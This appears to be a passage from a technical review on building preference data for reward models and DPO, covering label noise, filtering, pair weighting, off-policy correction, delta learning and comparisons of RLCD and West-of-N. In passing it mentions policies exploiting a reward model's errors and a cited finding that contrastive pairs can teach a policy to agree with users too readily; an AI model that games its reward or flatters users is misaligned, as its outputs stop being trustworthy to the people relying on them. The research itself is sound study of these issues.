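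Finishing on human labels also reduced the reward model's agreement with the judge, Qwen3-Omni, from 80.6% of musicality comparisons to 63.7%. This may be why about 30 machine labels for every human one did no harm here, while a 7:1 mixture could hurt RMBoost, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure. Starting with 4,000 machine labels gave worse results than using none, and the benefit levelled off at about 64,000.

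The last training stage has to resemble the intended use. When Ma and colleagues ended training on MusicEval, a set of human ratings of single clips, accuracy on their own test pairs fell from 71.1% to 69.0%. Oddly, results on MusicEval's test set also got worse. The clips in both stages of the main experiment came from the same 23 music generators, so the experiment mainly tests label noise. A developer with shifted text pairs would want to use on-policy pairs with reliable labels in the last stage, but this experiment can't show how well that works.

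### Dropping uncertain pairs

Dropping the labels in which a judge has low confidence removes noise, but it also removes examples of fine distinctions, because low-confidence pairs are usually close in quality.

The Gaussian model of label accuracy shows how much of each goes. Suppose the judge's error is as large as the spread in quality ($\sigma_D = \sigma_G = 1$), and the developer keeps the share $k$ of pairs on which the judge sees the largest gap. Label accuracy is then

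$$1 - \frac{k}{4}$$

Keeping every pair gives 75% correct labels, and keeping half gives 87.5%. But only about 34% of the close pairs, those with a true gap of at most 0.2, survive the cut to one half, and their labels barely improve, from 53% correct to about 55%. The filter keeps only the close pairs that the judge wrongly scores as far apart. If that error comes from a bias toward length, the surviving close pairs train the reward model to prefer longer responses.

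Ma and colleagues used a filter that needs no confidence score. They showed Qwen3-Omni each pair in both orders and kept the pair only if the verdict stayed the same, which left about 110,000 of 129,545 pairs. Swapping the order had changed the first candidate's win rate on musicality from 52% to 59%, which indicates position bias. They describe the discarded verdicts as hallucinations or "uncertain boundaries", and the uncertain ones presumably include many close pairs. The filter doesn't catch a bias towards something in the clip itself, because that bias can produce the same verdict in both orders.

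A developer can also filter by estimating how much each pair helps on a trusted set and keeping the most helpful ones. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* compares three such methods. When they kept only a small part of the data, the remaining preferred responses tended to be longer. Test loss also rose sharply for some methods, probably because the reward model came to rely on length and was then confidently wrong when the shorter response was better. Like West-of-N's likelihood filter, these methods need a length check before and after filtering.

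### Learning a weight for each pair

Filtering gives every pair a weight of 0 or 1. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* proposes a method for learning weights in between, from a small set of trusted pairs called the target set. The reward model never trains on the target set directly. It minimises the weighted loss $\sum_i w_i \ell_i$ on the large, noisy dataset, and the method repeats three steps:

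1. Train the reward model for a while with the current weights.
2. Work out how the loss on the target set would change if each training pair had counted slightly more. This derivative, taken through the training process, is called a metagradient.
3. Raise the weights of pairs that would lower the target loss and reduce the others, with a floor of zero.

Most of the experiments used a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, trained on votes from Arena, the chatbot comparison site. With a target set of 6,796 science, mathematics and coding pairs, weighting reduced the loss on separate test pairs from 0.663 to 0.557. The unweighted loss is hardly better than that from giving even odds on every pair, so the model had learned very little about this domain from ordinary training on Arena votes. In a comparison with the three filtering methods, the loss was 0.578 with weighting and 0.619 with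 the best filter. A model can lower its loss just by being less sure of its mistakes, so we can't infer from these results how many rankings improved.

Another experiment combined 45,000 human labels with 110,000 from Gemini 3 Flash. The mixture did worse than the human labels alone when all labels had equal weight, as happened with RMBoost's RLAIF pairs, but it did best when the weights were learned. Gemini had labelled pairs from the same pool as the human voters, so the two sources had similar responses and differed only in their labels. It is not yet known how well learned weights work with constructed pairs. A theoretical result suggests they could help, because in a simplified linear-regression problem, choosing the right examples improved results under covariate shift even when every label was correct.

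Trusted pairs are scarce. With a few thousand of them, reserving 250 as the target set and using the rest for ordinary training worked better than training on all of them, at every budget tried. To fit the weights to one policy, the target set should consist of on-policy pairs with reliable labels, and the developer needs separate pairs for the final test. If a biased judge labelled the target set, the weights would shift towards that bias.

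The learned weights can be reused for other models. A simple function, fitted with the small model, computes a pair's weight from text embeddings of the prompt and responses. It also improved reward models of up to 7 billion parameters and worked on pairs that weren't used to fit it.

### Reweighting old pairs for a changed policy

The remedies so far treat the policy as fixed, but it changes during reinforcement learning. Ackermann and colleagues propose Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling, which adjusts the reward model as the policy changes, without any new responses or labels.

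A misspecified reward model fitted to the starting policy's pairs is generally not the best fit for a later policy's pairs. Standard training is therefore an inconsistent estimator of the best reward model for the current policy. The direction of each policy update depends on the reward model, so it is generally wrong as well.

Importance weighting corrects this by multiplying each pair's loss by how much more often the current policy $\pi_i$ would produce the pair than the starting policy $\pi_1$:

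$$w(x, y_+, y_-) = \frac{\pi_i(y_+ \mid x)\,\pi_i(y_- \mid x)}{\pi_1(y_+ \mid x)\,\pi_1(y_- \mid x)}$$

If the policy is now twice as likely to write the preferred reply about the jumper as it was at the start, and three times as likely to write the other reply, the pair gets a weight of 2 × 3 = 6. The probability of the label cancels out of the weight because people's preferences between two given texts don't depend on which policy wrote them.

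Ideally, the reward model would be retrained after every policy update, but that would take far too much compute. Ackermann and colleagues instead train the policy on 100,000 samples, recompute the weights, retrain the reward model on the original pairs and start another stage. They also make the Kullback-Leibler penalty measure distance from the policy at the start of the stage instead of from the original policy, and they reset PPO's value function, the network that predicts expected reward. More frequent retraining gave worse final results, perhaps because the value function needs time to become accurate.

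#### Why long responses break the weights

If no weight exceeds $W$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the extra loss from having only $n$ pairs is at most

$$W\left(4\,\mathfrak{R}_n + C\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}\right)$$

where $C$ is the largest possible loss on a pair and $\mathfrak{R}_n$ measures how easily the reward model could fit random labels. The bracket shrinks as $n$ grows, typically in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so doubling $W$ takes about four times as many pairs to offset.

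$W$ is enormous for long responses because the weight is a product over every token of both responses. Suppose each token's log-ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1. For two 100-token replies, the log-weight has a variance of 2, and 50,000 weighted pairs are equivalent to about $50{,}000 \times e^{-2}$, or 6,800, unweighted ones. For two 500-token replies, the variance is 10, and the same dataset is equivalent to about two unweighted pairs. A few pairs then dominate training, and any wrong labels among them do far more damage than they would without weighting, so importance weighting can reduce the error from distribution shift but increase the error from label noise.

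The usual remedy is to flatten the weights. Ackermann and colleagues replace the ratio $\rho$ above with

$$\left(\frac{\rho}{\alpha + (1-\alpha)\rho}\right)^{\eta}, \qquad \alpha = 0.9,\; \eta = 0.001$$

This reintroduces some bias in return for lower variance.

#### What the experiments show

A large reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, replaced human judgement. It labelled 278,496 pairs from each starting policy and later compared the trained policies' responses with reference answers, giving the win rates in the table.

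| Policy and task | Standard training, % | Two stages, % | Three stages, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9 | 71.4 | 73.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 80.5 | 87.7 | 89.6 |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 47.3 | 63.4 | 75.4 |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 64.9 | 78.6 | 79.8 |
| Pythia 1B, chatbot | 21.3 | 25.3 | 24.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chatbot | 66.1 | 68.5 | 69.5 |

The staged method won every comparison, by a wide margin on summaries and a narrow one on chatbot prompts. It also won when GPT-4.1 nano did the labelling and judging, scoring 70.4% after three stages against 57.0%. For the smallest Pythia model, total running time rose by about a fifth, from 549 to 653 minutes.

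It is doubtful that the importance weights produced the gain. In a single run that changed only the reference point of the Kullback-Leibler penalty and kept the first reward model throughout, the win rate rose from 59.6% to 67.5%. The full method reached 71.7%, so about two thirds of the gain needed no new reward model. The remaining 4 points are not much larger than the differences between repeated runs. Ackermann and colleagues note that *ProRL* (2025) makes the same change to the penalty, under the name "reference resets".

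The flattening formula gives a stronger reason for doubt. With $\alpha = 0.9$, the fraction in brackets can't exceed 10, and $10^{0.001}$ is 1.0023, so no pair gets more than about 0.2% extra weight. A pair that has become $e^{100}$ times less likely still keeps 90% of its weight. A reward model trained this way should therefore be almost the same as one trained on the original pairs with equal weights. Much less severe flattening ($\alpha = 1$, $\eta = 0.03$) gave 72.2%, against 74.4% for the nearly equal weights, and the values in between showed no clear trend. The experiments lack a control run that retrains the reward model with equal weights at each stage. A retrained reward model has different accidental errors from the old one, and that alone might help a policy that has begun to exploit the old model's errors.

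Unflattened weights did work in a toy problem with two-dimensional actions and a tiny reward model, where three stages brought the policy close to the optimum and standard training stalled. Importance weighting is therefore sound in principle, but the language-model results are better evidence for training in stages with a moving reference point than for the weighting itself.

#### Why it is hard to use with shifted pairs

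The method requires the probability that the original source would produce each response. This is easy to obtain when the developer sampled every pair from a known starting policy. For RLCD pairs, the developer would have to divide by the response's probability under the contrasting prompt, which requires access to the generating model's token probabilities. Text edited by a person or a simple program has no such probability. With light rewrites, the ratios would be as extreme as in the $\beta$ analysis. The label term also doesn't cancel when labels are constructed, because they depend on how the developer made the pair.

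### Collecting new labels as the policy changes

Weighting only changes how much each existing response counts. If the starting policy never wrote a 600-token warning about hot water, no weight will produce one, but sampling new pairs from the current policy and labelling them can add one. The standard early example is Meta's repeated rounds of training for Llama 2 in 2023. Ackermann and colleagues avoid new human labels because they consider them costly and slow. Lambert estimates $1 to $10 per human preference, so 5,000 new pairs would cost $5,000 to $50,000, compared with less than $50 with a model as judge.

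Cheaper methods still collect new responses but spend less on labels. According to Ackermann and colleagues, Llama 3 and a 2024 recipe called RLHF Workflow sample from the current model in each round and let an existing reward model label the pairs. A second round of West-of-N likewise improved best-of-64 choices without new human judgements. But new responses don't help if the labels carry too little information. Ackermann and colleagues also tested a method that samples ten replies per prompt from the current policy, groups those that mean the same and prefers a reply from the largest group. It did worse than standard PPO in three of four comparisons, including 57.1% against 62.9% for Pythia 1B on summaries. Ackermann and colleagues had to write their own implementation, so the original might do better. Similarly, in the 2026 experiments in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, a reward model gained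 nothing from training on extreme responses with its own scores as labels.

Refreshing also brings back the close pairs that shifted pairs were meant to avoid, so a developer with a limited budget for human labels could spend it on the close pairs from the latest policy.

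## Evidence from training a policy directly on preference pairs

Much of the recent evidence on whether to draw preference pairs from the policy comes from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on the pairs without a separate reward model. These results apply only partly to reward models, because DPO also changes which responses the policy generates.

### How DPO learns from a pair

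The usual objective, reward minus a Kullback-Leibler penalty, has a known solution. The best policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and $Z(x)$ is the rescaling constant. Both responses share the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels in the difference between their rewards. Putting that difference into the Bradley-Terry loss gives the DPO loss:

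$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_- \mid x)}\right)$$

The policy's probabilities thus act as an implicit reward, but the loss depends only on the difference between the two terms. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and training makes a good reply about the wine-stained jumper $e^5$ times less likely and a bad one $e^{25}$ times less likely. The loss falls from 0.69 to 0.13, even though the policy now writes the good reply less often. The lost probability goes to other responses, which may be better or worse.

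In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) found that training a small Pythia model on pairs of its own responses made both the preferred and the rejected responses less likely. When they trained a larger Mistral model on pairs from UltraFeedback, the preferred responses became more likely. They attribute the difference partly to UltraFeedback's more distinct responses, which came from models of different ability. A larger contrast between responses can therefore help DPO in a way unrelated to label accuracy.

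### The case for on-policy responses

Tajwar and colleagues made the standard case for on-policy data. In one experiment, the true reward was highest for the shortest possible response, which the starting policy rarely wrote. Training on fresher samples from the policy shortened its responses faster. In another, the reward was highest for responses of about average length, and fresher samples made little difference. On-policy sampling therefore matters most when the starting policy rarely produces good responses.

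They also tested an on-policy version of DPO, which samples new responses, ranks them with a reward model and trains on the resulting pairs. It beat PPO and ordinary DPO when the best response length was far from the policy's usual length.

In most of these experiments, however, "on-policy" describes the responses used to update the policy, while the reward model that scored them had learned from a fixed set of pairs. In the hardest version, Tajwar and colleagues shortened 95% of the responses in that set so much that they hardly resembled the policy's. Training on fresh samples scored by this reward model still moved the policy towards short responses. Heavily shifted pairs were therefore good enough to train the reward model in this case, though length is about the easiest quality to extrapolate.

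### Policies that learned more from other models' responses

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, found that whether UltraFeedback's responses or on-policy ones are better for training depends on the policy. They used the same prompts for both sets and labelled both with PairRM, a preference model. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where a GPT-4 judge compares answers to 805 prompts with a reference model's. The last column shows how often PairRM preferred the starting policy's responses to UltraFeedback's.

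| Policy | Before DPO, % | After UltraFeedback pairs, % | After on-policy pairs, % | On-policy responses preferred, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6 | 27.7 | 34.0 | 62 |
| Zephyr-7B | 8.1 | 20.8 | 13.7 | 40 |
| Phi-2 | 5.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 23 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.4 | 7.2 | 4.9 | 35 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 22 |

On-policy pairs were clearly better for Llama and clearly worse for Zephyr. Phi-2 lost 1.6 points with on-policy pairs and gained 0.2 with UltraFeedback pairs. That gain is too small to mean much, but UltraFeedback pairs also outperformed on-policy pairs in both of Phi-2's second-round comparisons.

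Sun and colleagues explain the pattern with two stages of training. In the "preference injection" stage, the policy rarely writes good responses and benefits from diverse examples. In the "preference fine-tuning" stage, it already writes fairly good responses and benefits from high-quality examples, often its own. Zephyr appeared to move from the first stage to the second. After a round on off-policy UltraFeedback pairs, a round on on-policy pairs added 12.5 points, while more UltraFeedback pairs added 3.0. Training on UltraFeedback pairs and then on-policy pairs brought Zephyr to 33.3%, compared with 19.2% for two on-policy rounds.

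To identify the stage, they compare two responses from each source for every prompt and choose the source whose responses PairRM ranks higher more often. This rule picked the better source for 14 of 15 starting points across the five models. (The paper's formula for the score reverses the two counts, but its algorithm and results fit this reading.) In practice, following the rule means training on whichever source has better responses.

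The evidence that diversity itself helps is weaker. Sun and colleagues trained Zephyr on Llama-3's responses, which were better than UltraFeedback's but less diverse, and it gained 5.4 points, compared with 12.7 from UltraFeedback. But UltraFeedback mixes strong and weak models, so its pairs probably also have larger quality gaps, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of those gaps from that of diversity.

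Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, found a similar dependence on response quality with DPO and three other training methods. Most methods did best on a dataset's own responses when a stronger model had written them, and on the starting model's responses when the dataset's were weaker. With their own method, the starting model's responses worked better under a strong Kullback-Leibler penalty ($\beta = 0.1$), but the best results overall came from the stronger model's responses and a very weak penalty ($\beta = 0.003$). Matrenok and colleagues warn that such a weak penalty would be unstable in large training pipelines.

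### InCo-DPO

*InCo-DPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) combines the two sources within a single response. A stronger model writes the first few tokens and the policy writes the rest. For the jumper question, Qwen2.5-72B might write "Blot the stain with" and the policy would continue. The developer samples five such responses per prompt, scores them with the reward model ArmoRM, and pairs the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one.

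The length of the opening controls the balance between response quality and resemblance to the policy. Wang and colleagues measure resemblance with a consistency weight:

$$w(x, y) = \exp\left(\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\sum_v \pi(v \mid x, y_{<t})^2}\right)$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $v$ runs over all tokens that could appear there. The denominator is the average probability of a token that the policy samples at that position, so a response typical of the policy has a weight near 1. Most of the increase in ArmoRM's scores came from the first ten tokens. The scores fell beyond about 50 tokens, while consistency fell throughout. The next table gives results for Gemma-2-9B, with openings of a few tokens.

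| Source of the responses | ArmoRM score | Consistency weight | AlpacaEval 2, % | Arena-Hard, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen only | 0.151 | 0.54 | 65.8 | 54.6 |
| Gemma only | 0.147 | 0.91 | 68.4 | 56.8 |
| Gemma continuing Qwen's opening | 0.150 | 0.90 | 71.9 | 60.8 |
| Gemma rewriting Qwen's answer | 0.151 | 0.68 | 68.4 | 56.9 |

With Gemma, training on continuations scored 3.5 points higher on AlpacaEval and 4.0 points higher on Arena-Hard than training on on-policy pairs. With Llama-3-8B, the gains were 2.5 and 2.7 points. Some of this may come from tuning, because Wang and colleagues searched for the best settings for InCo-DPO but used previously recommended settings for on-policy pairs. They also sampled the continuations at a lower temperature (0.6 instead of 0.8), which makes the policy choose its most likely tokens more often. At 0.8, the AlpacaEval gain for Gemma falls to 2.2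 points.

The consistency weight averages over the whole response, so it can hide an unusual opening. In a 300-token answer, four tokens that are each $e^5$ times less likely than usual lower the weight by only about 6%. Having the policy continue from the opening still limits the shift. If the policy continues at its ordinary temperature, the probability ratio for the whole response equals the ratio for the opening alone. If Qwen writes an opening four times as often as the policy does, the ratio is 4 whether the answer has 50 tokens or 500.

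A higher ArmoRM score also doesn't guarantee a better response. In one case, the policy declined to give a specific event, but when its response opened with "A few years ago", it described one in detail and scored higher. If it invented the event, the refusal was the better answer.

### Learning from the difference between two weak responses

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) shows that the preferred response doesn't have to be as good as what the policy writes, contrary to what the results so far suggest. The hypothesis is that a policy can improve by learning the difference between two weak responses, even when imitating the better one would make the policy worse.

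The first test of this used the number of bold section headings in a response. Llama-3.2-3B normally wrote 5.9. Training it to imitate responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4, while DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, with nearly every word becoming a heading. DPO with the labels reversed gave an average of 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings had almost no effect. The policy had learned the direction of the difference and gone far beyond the number of headings in either response. It would presumably do the same with an unwanted difference, such as length.

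The main experiment used labels based on model size, as some recipes for reward models do. For each prompt, Qwen 2.5 3B wrote the preferred response and Qwen 2.5 1.5B wrote the rejected one. The policy, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, was about as good as the 3B model. DPO on these pairs raised its average on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. The original Tülu 3 preference data, which relied on much larger models and about $10,000 of GPT-4o labelling, gave 63.0. Pairs from the 1.5B and 0.5B models still raised the average to 59.3, although the better of those two models scored only 45.8.

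GPT-4o agreed with 80.5% of the size-based labels. Replacing them with GPT-4o's own labels gave an average of 62.9, so labels from a much stronger judge did not improve the results overall here.

Geng and colleagues then tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models. Performance rose with the average quality gap until the gap reached about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Once the preferred responses matched the policy's own level, improving them further helped little. Pairing the 72B model with the 32B or 14B model made the policy worse. Both responses became less likely during training, and Geng and colleagues suspect the policy was learning to avoid good behaviour.

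They also prove a version of the hypothesis for a simple classifier. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosine similarities of the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher to the true classifier. With enough dimensions and suitable training settings, the student very probably improves if

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0\,\omega$$

where $\omega$ measures how far the difference between the teachers' errors points in the same direction as the student's own errors. Randomly chosen errors are almost unrelated in high dimensions, so $\omega$ is usually close to zero. If $\alpha_0 = 0.8$ and the teachers differ by 0.1, $\omega$ has to be below 0.045. Two models from one family don't differ at random, however. If the larger one is wordier and the student is already too wordy, $\omega$ could be too large.

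### Delta learning in later open models

*Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models, describes using the method at scale. The developers first tried updating their older preference data with responses from better models, but this brought no improvement. Results improved when they widened the contrast between the two responses in each pair. They combined delta-learning pairs with GPT-judged pairs because each kind helped on different tasks. The preferred response was often the longer one, so they controlled for length, giving up some performance for shorter answers.

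Later work reports problems with taking every pair from the same two models. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) reports that pairs from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B underperformed, changing the average score across seven benchmarks by −1.0 to +1.6 points. It recommends using several generators for both the chosen and the rejected responses, so that the policy can't learn the preference entirely from patterns specific to one model. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that such pairs can also teach a policy to agree with users too readily, even when the data is unrelated to agreement.

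### Which of the policy's own responses to pair

A wide gap does not always help. Xiao and colleagues found that best-against-worst pairs stopped helping as the number of samples grew. They also compared responses at seven points in the distribution of reward scores: the minimum, the maximum, the mean $\mu$, and the points one and two standard deviations ($\sigma$) either side of the mean. For each of four starting models, they trained a separate policy on each of the 21 possible pairings. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for the pairings in which the preferred response was the best of 200.

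| Rejected response | Llama base, % | Llama Instruct, % | Mistral base, % | Mistral Instruct, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 16.8 | 43.1 | 15.9 | 33.5 |
| $\mu - 2\sigma$ | 19.1 | 48.1 | 19.6 | 34.2 |
| $\mu - \sigma$ | 18.6 | 47.8 | 17.3 | 31.7 |
| $\mu$ | 17.8 | 47.7 | 17.3 | 28.9 |
| $\mu + \sigma$ | 17.6 | 38.1 | 16.1 | 23.3 |
| $\mu + 2\sigma$ | 10.6 | 25.9 | 8.0 | 19.8 |

Llama Instruct did almost as well with an average rejected response as with one at $\mu - 2\sigma$, the point Xiao and colleagues call crucial. The worst of five samples, which they use as a substitute for that point, is also closer to $\mu - \sigma$, because the expected minimum of five normal draws is 1.16 standard deviations below the mean. Avoiding the extreme seems to matter more than hitting an exact point, at least for this model.

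The poor results at the bottom of the table have two possible causes. Xiao and colleagues think the policy can't distinguish such similar responses. But the reward model also ranks pairs of excellent responses less reliably, so many of the labels may be wrong.

### What applies to a separate reward model

DPO and reward-model training use the same Bradley-Terry loss, so some problems seen in DPO should also appear in reward models. For example, a reward model trained on the bold-heading pairs could learn to favour headings, as the policy did.

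Response quality, however, matters differently for DPO than for reward models. In most of these studies, "quality" means how good the responses are, especially the preferred one, and not how accurate the labels are. DPO changes the probability of the responses in the pair, so it matters whether the preferred one is good. A reward model only has to rank them, and it can learn which of two mistakes is worse from a correctly labelled pair of poor answers. It has to make that distinction if the policy often makes both mistakes.

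Phi-2's own responses were poor material for DPO, and the rule proposed by Sun and colleagues would replace them with responses from UltraFeedback. But a reward model used to train Phi-2 would have to score Phi-2's responses from the first update onward. Applying the rule to the reward model's training data could therefore remove the responses most relevant to that task.

DPO is also sensitive to how likely each response is under the policy. Raising one response's probability takes probability from others, while a reward model can raise one score without lowering another. Geng and colleagues' explanation for the harm from the 72B pairs therefore wouldn't apply to a reward model. The InCo-DPO experiments suggest that some of the damage from shifted text depends on the training loss. When Wang and colleagues gave unlikely responses less weight in the loss, rewriting's score on AlpacaEval rose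 from 68.4% to 75.7%, ahead of continuation at 73.1%, but it stayed behind continuation on Arena-Hard.

DPO results may therefore overstate how much unfamiliar wording harms a separate reward model. Razin and colleagues' finding that explicit reward models usually handle paraphrases better supports this. But a strong DPO result doesn't show that the same pairs would train a good reward model. None of these comparisons involved training separate reward models on the competing sets of pairs and testing how well they ranked the policy's responses.

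## When shifted pairs are the better choice

Shifted pairs are worth using when the better labels help the reward model more than the unfamiliar responses hurt it. That depends on how accurate the judge is, especially on close pairs, and how reliably the generator can make a response better or worse on request. It also depends on the size of the shift, whether the developer has human-labelled or on-policy pairs to mix in, and how hard they will optimise the policy.

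Adding human labels reduces the benefit of shifted pairs. When Yang and colleagues mixed 20% human-labelled pairs into both the RLCD and the RLAIF data from LLaMA-7B, RLCD's policy still won more often, but its win rate fell from 85.4% to 55.8% on helpfulness and from 84.8% to 68.9% on harmlessness. The human labels apparently made up for much of the weak judge's noise, so constructing the labels helped less.

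A reward model must make finer distinctions when responses are optimised harder against it. If quality is normally distributed, the best of four responses is on average 0.73 standard deviations better than the second best, but with 64 responses the gap is only about 0.38. A reward model trained mostly on obvious winners may be good enough for best-of-4 sampling but too coarse for best-of-64. Reinforcement learning also changes the responses. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) warns that a reward model's agreement with labels on a fixed set of stories does not establish that its preferences will be reliable on stories the policy writes later.

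### The break-even contrast

The Gaussian model of label accuracy gives the difference in mean quality, $\Delta$, at which constructed labels from contrasting prompts become as accurate as a judge's labels on on-policy pairs:

$$\Delta = \sigma_G\sqrt{2}\;\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\frac{\sigma_G}{\sigma_D}\right)$$

Here $\sigma_G$ is the spread of response quality, $\sigma_D$ is the spread of the judge's errors, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations.

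Matching the judge's overall accuracy does not mean matching it on close pairs. When the quality gap is near zero, both accuracies rise from one half in a straight line, with a slope of $\Delta/(4\sigma_G^2)$ for constructed labels and $1/(2\sqrt{\pi}\,\sigma_D)$ for the judge. They are equal when

$$\Delta = \frac{2\,\sigma_G^2}{\sqrt{\pi}\,\sigma_D} \approx 1.13\,\frac{\sigma_G^2}{\sigma_D}$$

The table gives both thresholds in units of $\sigma_G$ and the share of pairs whose gap would be at most 0.2. That share is 11% for on-policy pairs.

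| Judge's error $\sigma_D$ | Judge's accuracy | $\Delta$ to match it overall | Close pairs left | $\Delta$ to match it on close pairs | Close pairs left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 9% | 1.1 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 1.5 | 7% | 2.3 | 3% |
| 0.3 | 0.91 | 1.9 | 5% | 3.8 | 0.3% |

A better judge therefore means that a larger shift is needed for the same benefit. If the policy's average quality is midway between the averages for the two prompts, the pair's Kullback-Leibler divergence from on-policy sampling is $\Delta^2/(4\sigma_G^2)$. Matching the weakest judge in the table overall requires a divergence of 0.23 nats, and matching the strongest requires 0.88. If a developer also wants labels on close pairs to be as good as the strongest judge's, almost no close pairs would be left.

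Yang and colleagues' helpfulness data exceeds these thresholds. The accuracy of their 7B judge puts the overall break-even at $0.21\,\sigma_G$, and the accuracy of the constructed labels implies that the prompts achieved $0.66\,\sigma_G$. With 30B data, the break-even was $0.58\,\sigma_G$ overall and $0.62\,\sigma_G$ on close pairs, and the prompts achieved $0.91\,\sigma_G$. Yet the two 30B policies were about equally helpful, so exceeding the break-even by a modest margin evidently does not guarantee a better policy.

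### What the calculation omits

The formula's main omission is any harm from changes in length, tone or format. It gives the same result for a contrast that changes only quality as for one that also doubles the length of every good answer.

The Gaussian judge also makes only random errors. *DeDPO* (2026), a paper on image preferences, compares two sets of labels that are each about 80% accurate. A vision-language model produced one set, and the other is the true labels with a random 20% flipped. The paper treats them as different problems because the model's errors follow identifiable patterns. If the judge has a strong bias, the break-even understates the value of constructed labels, provided that the prompts don't introduce the same bias.

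The judge's accuracy also varies by prompt. Pan and colleagues point out that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement. Suppose a judge is right on 95% of pairs for half the prompts and 55% for the other half, while constructed labels are right on 75% everywhere. Both are right on 75% of pairs overall, but using the judge on the first half and constructed labels on the second would raise accuracy to 85%. It may therefore be better to choose a recipe for each type of prompt than one for the whole dataset.

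A gain in label accuracy does not produce an equal gain in reward model accuracy, as the random grades in the experiment by Afsharrad and colleagues showed. A lead of a few points in label accuracy is therefore a weak reason to accept a large shift.

### Why West-of-N and RMBoost disagree about RLCD

Pace and colleagues report that adding West-of-N pairs to human data improves a reward model more than adding RLCD pairs does, and they attribute the difference to RLCD's off-policy responses. Shen and colleagues report the opposite in the RMBoost paper. RLCD beats West-of-N in all 24 comparisons in their accuracy table, by 0.4 to 3.5 points and by 1.7 on average. The comparisons cover four reward models and three datasets, with and without the original pairs.

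The two papers tested quite different versions of the recipes.

| | Pace and colleagues | Shen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of West-of-N responses | The policy | Apparently PaLM 2-L |
| Source of RLCD responses | PaLM 2 Bison for summaries, the original LLaMA data for dialogue | PaLM 2-L |
| RLCD prompts for summaries | One adjective, such as "accurate" or "inaccurate" | Three criteria, each explained |
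| Base model for West-of-N | Pairwise model trained on half the human data | Not stated |
| N | 64 | Not stated |
| Share of original pairs in training | One half | None, or 50% to 70% |
| Tests | Human-labelled pairs, best-of-64, PPO | Pairs labelled by people or GPT-4, best-of-9 |

The choice of generator could explain both results. Pace and colleagues sampled West-of-N pairs from the policy, but they used PaLM 2 Bison for the RLCD summaries because their fine-tuned T5 summariser could not take the adjectives into account. The RLCD responses therefore differed from the policy's in both prompt and model. In the RMBoost experiments, PaLM 2-L generated the responses for every recipe, so West-of-N apparently had no advantage from the choice of generator.

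The base model and N could also matter a great deal. In Pace and colleagues' experiments, the gains shrank with a less accurate base model, and the extra pairs did harm when N = 2. A weak base model or a small N would explain West-of-N's poor results in the RMBoost table, but nobody can check this without those two details.

Human data is a less likely explanation. RLCD's average lead over West-of-N in the RMBoost table is 1.6 points with synthetic pairs alone and 1.8 points with the original pairs mixed in. The human labels may still have mattered, because Pace and colleagues used them to train the base model that chose the West-of-N pairs.

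Differences between the tests explain at most part of the disagreement. For UltraFeedback, Shen and colleagues paired the best and worst of four responses and kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least 1.5, which suits a reward model trained on pairs with an obvious winner. RLCD did well there even though they had told PaLM 2-L to write a bad response "that a good LLM will not generate". But RLCD also led on question answering and Reddit summaries, where they applied no such filter. Both papers measured accuracy on human-labelled Reddit pairs, so a difference in metric can't fully explain the disagreement either. The best-of-9 test doesn't help, because it compares RMBoost with each of the other recipes but doesn't compare RLCD with West-of-N.

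The results support only the narrower conclusions that West-of-N works well when a fairly accurate base model selects from a large sample of the policy's responses, and that RLCD works well when a strong generator follows detailed contrasting prompts. Neither paper shows that off-policy responses caused RLCD's weaker results in Pace and colleagues' experiments. *CroCo* (2026) has a similar limitation. DPO gained much less from another model's pairs than from the policy's own, but changing the generator also changed things other than the pairs' distance from the policy.

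### The nearest controlled comparisons

A fair test would use the same generator, judge, prompts and budget for every recipe. No 2026 study appears to have done this. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) fixes the budget, but it compares human labels with a judge's labels on pairs of responses to the same prompt, so it has no shifted pairs. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* changes only the labels on a fixed set of prompts and responses, but it does not test constructed labels. Its judge agreed with the human votes on 68.1% of pairs.

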